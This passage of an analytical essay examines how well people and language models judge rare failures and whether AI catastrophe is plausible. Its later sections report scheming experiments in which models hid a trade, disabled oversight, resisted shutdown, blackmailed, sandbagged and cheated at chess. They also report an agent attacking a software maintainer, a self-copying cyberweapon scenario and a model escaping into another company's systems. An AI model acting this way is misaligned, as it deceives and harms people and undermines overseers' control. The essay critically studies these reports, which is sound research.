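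Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd, whose own forecasts were part of the comparison, had given a 7 per cent chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

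One of the most accurate forecasts was *AI 2027*, a detailed story about very rapid AI development. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. According to the psychological experiments, people should overrate vivid scenarios like this one, but anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have been badly wrong about the speed. The match covers only the early part of the story and is not evidence that the rest will come true.

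### Good answers and unsuccessful experiments

Forecasts about biology have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most predicted it would happen after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the institute published in July 2025, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level within months of the survey. On questions in their own specialities, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent and o3 scored 43.8 per cent, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

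The specialists accurately described what would change their minds, AI matching the virologists, but expected it years too late. That mistake could have changed a decision about risk. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, but at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. A team that ignored risks below 1 per cent a year would have dropped the epidemic based on the first estimate but kept it based on the second.

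A laboratory trial then surprised people in the other direction. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks and very little instruction to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It let one group use the internet and the other use language models as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to forecast the share of each group that would complete all three tasks.

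| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated the novices rather than the AI. Their forecast for people without language models was more than four times too high. Perhaps they could picture each step so easily that they forgot how hard it is for a beginner, which would be consistent with the simulation heuristic. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small and that this is a single result.

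Only about nine novices succeeded in total, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. Still, it shows that a beginner using a model that scores well on questions about laboratory work may be unable to do the work. A filter based only on those scores would have overestimated the danger from these models, but dismissing the risk until a novice succeeded might have meant ignoring a real warning.

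### From capabilities to catastrophes

For AI to cause a catastrophe, it has to be capable enough, it or its users have to do something harmful, and the protections have to fail. A good forecaster of capabilities has shown skill at judging only the first of these, though it can matter a great deal. In mid-2026 the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median specialist put the chance at 2 per cent if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). On those figures, someone who wrongly expected slow progress would underestimate the risk fivefold. Forecasting test scores can't establish whether 10 per cent is itself too high or too low.

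So far, neither side of the argument has proved more accurate than the other. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people answered the 38 short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected. This was a weak test, because the groups were so similar in accuracy. The laboratory trial gave a similar result. Before it, the middle half of all forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 anywhere from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who forecast the trial best, the range was still about 70-fold. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates and nine raised theirs.

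Waiting to see whether disasters happen would not help much in telling whose risk estimate is better, because years without a disaster are weak evidence. If one person puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent, ten years without an epidemic would raise the odds in favour of the first estimate by only about 13 per cent, even though the second estimate is five times the first.

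*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters can build a track record. A safety team can do something similar with each step in a scenario. The claim that AI cannot answer a virologist's questions was already a poor reason to dismiss an outbreak in 2025. The trial gave better support to the claim that beginners will fail in the laboratory, but only for the models they used, so the team would need to repeat it as models improved.

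## How well do language models judge failures they have never seen?

People are trying out language models on safety work in fields including radiotherapy, where the Therac-25 accidents happened. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked for the root causes of clinical incidents and matched human experts' analyses more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025), models detected the most severe incidents in a curated set of reports about as well as people did. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) reviews engineers' attempts to use models for fault trees and other kinds of hazard analysis. Projects such as curl now receive vulnerability reports written mostly with AI. A model that sorts reports or ranks hazards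 is acting as a plausibility filter.

Language models may misjudge unfamiliar failures because of how they are trained. A model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. It may give a sentence a low probability because the event is rare, because people seldom write about it, or because it cannot happen. Text is also a poor sample of the world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that the internet overrepresents unlikely events and contains a great deal of fantasy. A system that had learned only which words usually go together could rate a failure nobody has ever described much as it rates nonsense.

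How well a model judges failures it has never seen depends partly on the task. Thinking up unusual scenarios, ranking them, and revising a ranking when new evidence arrives are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

### The explorer and the brake

The earliest of these experiments compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) found that models usually gave the impossible sentence a lower probability, but were less reliable at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

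Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, tested finer distinctions. They wrote 70 phrases with several endings each. For "baking a cake inside", the endings included "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) and "a sigh" (inconceivable). They then measured how unexpected each ending was to five models, the largest of which was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

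surprisal = −log P(ending | beginning)

On average, surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable in every model. A simpler program that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not reliably separate any of the four categories from its neighbours, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. Hu and colleagues also followed one model through its training and found that the gap between improbable and impossible appeared later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories. People also had trouble telling these two categories apart. Among 149 participants, 12 per cent of answers about impossible phrases called them improbable, and 7 per cent of answers about improbable phrases called them impossible.

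An average can hide the cases that matter most to a safety team. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested language models on pairs of sentences in which the impossible one used more closely related words. For example, an explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket but a brake could not, even though the word "brake" is associated with cars. On such pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability about half the time or more. Larger models did no better. Real accidents often combine things that people seldom write about together, such as a tsunami and an emergency generator. A filter that relied on these probabilities could discard such accidents and keep impossible ones described in familiar words.

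The models may still contain the information needed to make these judgments. Lepori and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences, such as an improbable one and an impossible one. They averaged the differences in activity and used the result to classify new pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, this worked as well as or better than using sentence probabilities, even on pairs designed to mislead.

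All of these experiments used models that are now old and small, and Michaelov and colleagues deliberately chose models that had not been trained to answer questions. A 2026 chatbot would almost certainly say no if asked whether a brake can write a parking ticket. The experiments are better evidence of what models learn from prediction alone than of how well current systems judge.

### A raid that "didn't happen"

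On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about it hours later, it replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and suggested that such claims came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's system did not make the same mistake.

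The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, so the model could not have known about the raid without looking it up. But it flatly denied the raid, when "I have no information after 2024" would have been accurate. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) concludes that the main fault was the system's inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. If the system flagged the question because it was odd, it was checking strange claims least, which is the Oroville team's mistake on a smaller scale.

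Models often don't mention that their knowledge is out of date. In the fact-checking tests of *CANDY* (2025), they acknowledged their cutoff date less than 30 per cent of the time on average, although one did so more than 95 per cent of the time.

Search helps only if the model draws the right conclusion from what it finds. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a model that judged videos by their content and labeled a real construction accident fake because it rated a steel bar impaling someone as "highly improbable". A second model could look for outside evidence, but it treated a lack of evidence as proof that an event had not happened. That reasoning correctly identified a video about an asteroid hitting the moon as fake, since a real collision would have been widely reported. But an accident on one building site, or the first failure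 of a new kind of machine, might leave no trace online. A model therefore needs to estimate how much evidence there would be if the report were true.

### Good descriptions, poor ratings

Car makers have to rate the danger of each possible malfunction under the international standard ISO 26262. Engineers judge how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, how badly people could be hurt, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. They then use a fixed table to convert these judgements into a rating. The lowest rating is QM, for which ordinary quality control is enough, and the rest run from A to D, the most demanding.

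*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on cases from real car projects that certified safety engineers had already analysed. All 3,000 cases in the collection involve the same malfunction, a car producing drive force when it should not, in different traffic, weather and road conditions. The models were very good at naming who was in danger but much worse at describing how the accident would unfold. No model scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the engineers' account. The descriptions sounded plausible but tended to omit details that affect whether a driver can avoid the crash, such as a bend, a slippery surface or the distance to the next car.

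The ratings were also poor. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. A few fixed rules, such as "assign the highest severity if a pedestrian is involved", scored 0.171 and beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

For a plausibility filter, the worst mistake is to rate a case QM when engineers had rated it A, B or C. Models did this in 14.9 per cent of the cases engineers had rated A, B or C. When Wu and colleagues told them to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0 per cent. The same instruction raised one model's overall accuracy from 24 to 53 per cent, probably because QM was so often the correct answer. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the prompt that dismissed more hazards. Reading the explanations would not necessarily have helped. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting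 and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against taking a long rationale as a sign of a good forecast.

Asking one model the same question ten times is a weak substitute for asking ten people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models' judgements of likelihood varied far less than people's, even when the researchers changed the setting that controls randomness. A model may therefore give ten similar answers to a question on which experts would disagree.

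Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction and scored each answer by its agreement with the engineers, so they did not measure whether models could identify dangers the engineers had missed. The real flaws that AI tools found in curl are better evidence that models can add to what engineers find. But those flaws were in existing code that a programmer could check, so finding them is an easier test than proposing an accident nobody has thought of.

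The tool can also introduce its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied hazard analysis to AI-assisted safety tools and found dangers such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors.

### Sorting hospital reports

Hospitals in Minnesota must report 29 kinds of serious event to the state. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 5,074 fictional incident reports that another model had written using details from real Japanese cases. Some reports contained every fact needed for a decision. Others left out an important fact, which the tested model could request from a simulated records system. In a third group, the facts were complete but the state's rules were ambiguous, so the correct response was to answer "uncertain" and pass the case to a person.

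| Model | Correct, complete reports | Correct, missing facts | Correct, ambiguous rules | Ambiguous cases called reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 72.4% |

Most of these errors were false alarms. GPT-5.5 dismissed at most 1.2 per cent of the ambiguous cases as not reportable, compared with up to 10.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.8 per cent for GPT-5. Han and colleagues worry that so many unnecessary reports would overwhelm safety staff, as worthless bug reports overwhelmed curl's volunteers.

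The car and hospital results point in opposite directions, so language models can't be described as generally too dismissive or too anxious. Old scores may also not hold for newer models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally accurate on complete reports, but GPT-5.5 recognised ambiguity more than eight times as often.

The models usually asked for missing facts, but GPT-5.5 asked no questions in 16 per cent of the incomplete cases, and three models specialised in medicine asked none in about 99 per cent. A model that doesn't ask gets no new facts with which to revise its first judgement.

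### When a trend breaks

Forecasting questions can test models on events whose outcomes were not in their training data. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on 1,367 events and found that the stronger models' probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by five percentage points or less on average. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), training reduced the same kind of error from about 17 points to five.

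That average error is small enough for many business decisions but far too large to support a low cutoff. If a model puts a failure at one in 1,000 when the true chance is one in 100, its error is 0.9 percentage points. This tenfold underestimate would barely change the average, but it could decide whether a team studies the failure.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested harder forecasts, in which growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. They gave models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the early part of a series and asked for a range of future values. In 50 simulated epidemics that a public-health intervention later brought under control, the more capable models made worse forecasts. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed ranking. When growth was linear before a similar crash, the correlation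 was +0.61.

Real measles data from 1928 to 1962 gave a similar result. More capable models forecast cases more accurately two weeks ahead but less accurately 20 weeks ahead. The measles result is stronger evidence than the paper's results for Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation, because Merrill and colleagues used every measles season with adequate data but chose the other three cases knowing that the trend had broken.

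The more capable models were no worse at accounting for a possible collapse. The low end of their ranges hardly changed, while the high end rose with the growth. The high end was therefore more accurate in a severe measles season but much too high in mild seasons, which are far more common. A planner who cares mainly about the worst case might accept that trade, but it would be expensive for anyone who had to buy hospital beds based on the forecast.

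A model can identify a scenario and still give it too little weight, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in its forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s. It wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", then continued "But following the trend", and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues also told models what the numbers represented. For Covid-19, when models were given the country and start date, the more capable ones again forecast better than the less capable ones. For hyperinflation, the added context made no difference, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.

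Yes-or-no questions hid the problem. When Merrill and colleagues turned the same kind of range into a forecast of whether a value would pass a single threshold, the more capable models scored better. A model could therefore be good at predicting whether a danger will pass some level but unreliable about how far past it the danger might go.

### Tests without an answer key

None of these studies tests novel failures directly. The car cases share a known malfunction, the hospital cases come from an official list of events, and the forecasts concern quantities that people already track. To score an answer, researchers need to know the right one, which is difficult to establish for a failure that has never happened.

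Researchers could invent extreme scenarios, but a model may recognise one as artificial. If it then calls the scenario implausible, it may be judging correctly that somebody made it up. If it takes the scenario very seriously, it may have learned that safety tests reward caution. Either answer could be a poor guide to how the model would treat an equally strange report from a real plant. Two patient-safety experts did find Han and colleagues' invented reports realistic, rating them at least 4.5 out of 5 on average, but the reports described familiar kinds of hospital accident.

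Real failures that happened after a model's training ended would make better test material, especially if researchers mixed them with false reports that sounded just as odd. With web search off, the model could list ways a system might fail and rank them. The researchers could then give it inspection records one at a time and see whether the ranking changed. They would have to keep collecting new failures, because later models would have been trained on reports of the old ones.

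## Is AI catastrophe too implausible to plan for?

People disagree most about the AI scenario in which systems pursue goals that nobody intended, take control from humanity and keep it. Nothing like this has happened, and the systems that could do it may not exist yet. Some critics think the scenario is too speculative to deserve much of a planner's time. Others accept that a catastrophe is possible but dislike the way people argue for that view.

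### What the critics object to

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an influential sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further observation could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was already on course to do so. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different on this account, because more observation now would probably not reveal whether the war will happen.

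By that definition, calling a risk speculative is a reason to study it. When the asteroid had a 2 per cent chance of impact, the sensible response was to keep measuring its path, but with AI, people disagree about what to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubting the danger is how organisations adopt technology. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that a system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips stole them because that was quicker, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

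A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for and can investigate by examining a system's internal workings. They would rely mostly on general defences that also work against human criminals, such as better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure. They again favour resilience over extraordinary government powers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), but note that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Planners should check that these general defences are in place before using them as a reason to drop the AI scenario.

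The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes several of these assumptions in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that controls are enough if AI systems have the wrong goals. The speed of adoption matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on there being time for small failures to come to light before a system is given an important job.

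*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) treats catastrophe as credible but calls most accounts of loss of control "comparatively vague". Dubber and Lazar argue that these accounts show a disaster is conceivable without explaining how a misaligned system would do large-scale damage, so officials have nothing to act on and may conclude that they can wait. They describe a route that does not require superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), in which a state builds an autonomous system for cyberattacks and loses control of it. Because the system is software, it can keep operating by copying itself, whereas a rogue military drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition.

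Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, come closest to rejecting AI catastrophe as a planning scenario. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many assumed that machines would become conscious or autonomous, and calculations of the timing or probability of disaster were very common. Almost none considered the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Because public attention is limited, they want more of it to go to how AI is built, owned and used now.

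Their review fairly criticizes many of those papers but is weak evidence about the danger. They searched two journal databases in September 2024, so they missed most experiments on deceptive models, because researchers usually publish these as preprints and many came later. A conclusion can also be true even if many people argue for it badly.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue against demanding a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, because people can sometimes predict the outcome of a contest without predicting the moves. A beginner can't foresee a chess champion's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but the beginner can still be almost certain of losing.

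The chess prediction is safe for reasons that may not apply to AI. Champions have a long record of beating beginners, both players start with the same pieces, and both want to win. Against AI, people would start out controlling the power stations, the factories and the off switch, and even a champion can lose to a weak player after giving away enough pieces. The analogy also assumes that the AI system is much more capable than its opponents and has a goal incompatible with their survival. If both assumptions are true, it hardly matters that nobody can list the moves it would make. Most of the dispute is about whether they are true.

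The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence against an AI catastrophe. AI systems that can outwit their makers in most fields have no track record, so optimists and pessimists alike would expect to have seen no catastrophe yet. But the missing record doesn't support the pessimists' case either. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Bareis and colleagues quote, says that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence", and points to physical limits on chips and falling research productivity. Arguments for catastrophe that don't depend on runaway growth need less evidence.

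### Too vague or too specific

People who warn of an AI catastrophe in general terms are soon asked exactly how it would happen. The warning sounds empty if they don't answer, but answering means choosing a specific story, and each added detail makes that story less probable. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system kills most people with biological weapons in 2030 and hunts down survivors with drones. A biologist might doubt the weapons and an engineer might doubt the drones, and both could be right. If the person who gave the warning replies that the details were only illustrative, critics take this as a retreat to the vague claim.

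Small chances can add up here, as they did for the dam team's dropped failures. If there were 50 separate routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, the total would be about 5 per cent. However, having many routes does not show that any of them would work. If all 50 would fail for the same reason, for instance because no AI system could hide its intentions for long, the total would be close to zero.

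It seems fair to ask for one coherent route to catastrophe, without treating it as a forecast. Dubber and Lazar's runaway cyberweapon passes this pathway test. Their scenario might still be improbable, since a state would have to build the weapon, lose control of it and then fail to stop it. But it has a mechanism, and planners can use it to prepare, for example by protecting the power grid from that kind of attack.

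### Six steps to 5 per cent

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose an intermediate level of detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper divides the claim into six steps, without specifying any weapons, and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have come true.

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. They don't have to be conscious, so the argument avoids one of the assumptions that Bareis and colleagues criticise. An existential catastrophe here is roughly an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

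| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised tools may do the work instead |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training and testing may remove the dangerous ones |
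| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the problem |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | AI systems might create a good future |

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about testing mainly affects steps 3 and 4. Carlsmith partly agrees with it. He expects ordinary tests to expose many dangerous systems unless the systems deceive the testers, and he expects accidents to provoke a response, as nuclear accidents did in the United States. But he thinks these checks could fail if AI improves too quickly for people to learn from accidents, if a system keeps behaving well long after its release, or if careful companies lose out to reckless ones.

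Small changes to the probabilities change the total a lot. If the first five each rose by ten percentage points, the total would be 12 per cent, and if they each fell by ten, it would be just under 2 per cent. Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave about 1 and 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood. He first published the argument in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now puts step 1 at 95 per cent would get 7.5 per cent with the other steps unchanged.

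Critics object that such numbers have no real basis. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, accepts that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of AI catastrophe, and that each estimate reflects one person's judgement. Bareis and colleagues add that a number makes a guess look objective. Carlsmith says that his numbers should be "held very lightly", but prefers them to phrases such as "significant risk" because they make it easier to see where people disagree. That is a good reason to publish them, though anyone who quotes the 5 per cent should also quote the range.

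The range matters less when planners only have to decide whether to keep the scenario on a list. Even 1 per cent by 2070 is about one in 5,000 a year, which is far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. To justify dropping a scenario with such large consequences, a critic has to argue that even Carlsmith's lowest figure is many times too high, not just that the estimate is uncertain.

### Do extra steps lower the answer?

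Yudkowsky calls one suspected flaw in this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call anything almost certain, so each extra step tends to lower the result. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has about a 90 per cent chance of being true, but someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent would put it at no more than 35 per cent.

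People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and two dangerous steps each have a 90 per cent chance of happening in a careless world and a 10 per cent chance in a careful one. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall. The chance of both is 41 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent you get by multiplying the overall chances, because if the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one. Similarly, if AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, people's safeguards are probably worse than they seem today.

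A catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit his steps.

In reply to the general objection, he says that an argument with few steps can hide the conditions it depends on. Someone asked only whether AI will take over by 2070 may forget that people would have to build the systems, use them and then fail to correct them. Fischhoff's experiment on unlikely combinations suggests that this is a real danger, and some outcomes do require many things to go wrong.

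Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak support because he deliberately made his answers consistent. A better test would give the long version to one group of forecasters and the short version to another. If the short version produced much higher estimates, at least one of the two biases would be affecting the forecasts, but the test would not show which.

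Carlsmith has two broader doubts about his own argument. Visions of the future this specific usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to account for both in his estimates but found it hard.

### Grading the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, tried to judge plausibility without estimating a probability. They chose eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control and examined 19 studies that had tested models for these properties. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

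Three raters scored each assessment on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it claims to. Content validity is whether it covers all the important parts of that property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Each score was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". If any score was "insufficient", the evidence counted as speculative. If none was "insufficient" and two or more were "reasonable", the property counted as highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found evidence against it. Any other combination counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible.

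Uuk and colleagues then combined the results for each property, and checked how far a stricter or more generous rater might have changed them.

| Property | Assessments | Strict rater | Verdict | Generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
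| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal) | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training is scored) | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing, for example, that it is in a test) | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
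| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Their overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent could both accept the verdict. A newspaper reader would probably take it to mean "unlikely", which is a good reason to explain the scale whenever anyone quotes the result.

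The method also made the middle grade, weak evidence, the most likely outcome. Nearly four in five individual ratings were "caution", and a study with mostly "caution" scores and no "insufficient" is graded as weak evidence. The three raters all belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training powerful AI, and this might have inclined them towards a more alarming verdict. All three agreed on 60 per cent of the 75 scores, and they gave three different ratings on only one.

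Other limits could make the danger look smaller than it is. The studies tested models released by mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. Uuk and colleagues considered each property separately, although several together could be more dangerous than any one alone. They also left out scenarios in which people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer supervise it.

### Contrived settings

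Several experiments have found models scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend. Some models concealed an illegal trade from a manager, disabled a means of oversight, interfered with a shutdown command, or blackmailed a fictional employee to protect their goal.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that much of this research repeats the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists thought they had taught apes to use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences in sign language. When he later reviewed the video recordings, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

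Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, find similar prompting in the AI experiments. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways to reach its goal. In a study of sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers instructed or trained models to underperform, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. Some of the alarm also comes from how the experiments are framed. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another was better, might waver between the two. Wavering between finishing a task and shutting down is much the same behaviour, but nobody would consider the dessert case a threat to humanity.

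They also object to reliance on anecdotes, missing control groups and language that attributes human intentions to models. But they say they want better methods because the risk should be taken seriously, and they accept that some results are stronger than others. When a model called o3 played chess against a powerful program, it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games, and they think the claim that it often cheated is justified.

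One answer to the criticism is that stress tests are supposed to be extreme. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the goals, pressure, hints and supervision that a model receives to find out what causes scheming. It says that its results are not estimates of how often models scheme in real use. Car crash tests are also useful even though they don't show how often drivers crash. But this defence covers only claims about what models can do and what makes them do it, so it does not support a headline saying that AI systems generally blackmail people.

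Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster on stage but wouldn't hurt anyone in real life. The comparison is less reassuring when the model has real tools, because an AI agent that deletes a company's files does the same damage whether or not it was playing a role.

### Reports from real use

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for similar behaviour outside the laboratory. They collected about 3.4 million posts published on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each post mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included a screenshot or a shared conversation. One language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded about 95 per cent of them. A second model scored the rest from 0 to 9, and was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. After removing duplicates,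 the team had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

In the highest-scoring case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used graphing library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly tell it to do this.

That case is good evidence that agents can go beyond their instructions in harmful ways without a researcher setting up a test to provoke them. The total of 698 is harder to interpret. Almost three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, a grade for behaviour that was minor, only partly documented or of uncertain credibility. The count also includes open disobedience, which is not scheming because nothing is hidden. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident.

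The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, so growing attention to the subject doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. But people may also have given AI agents more work, and without knowing how much more, nobody can calculate whether each agent misbehaved more often.

The escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems supports both sides. OpenAI's safeguards failed, but the company then tightened them, the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect and Carlsmith hopes for. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European reporting rules have important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported.

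### Experiments nobody should run

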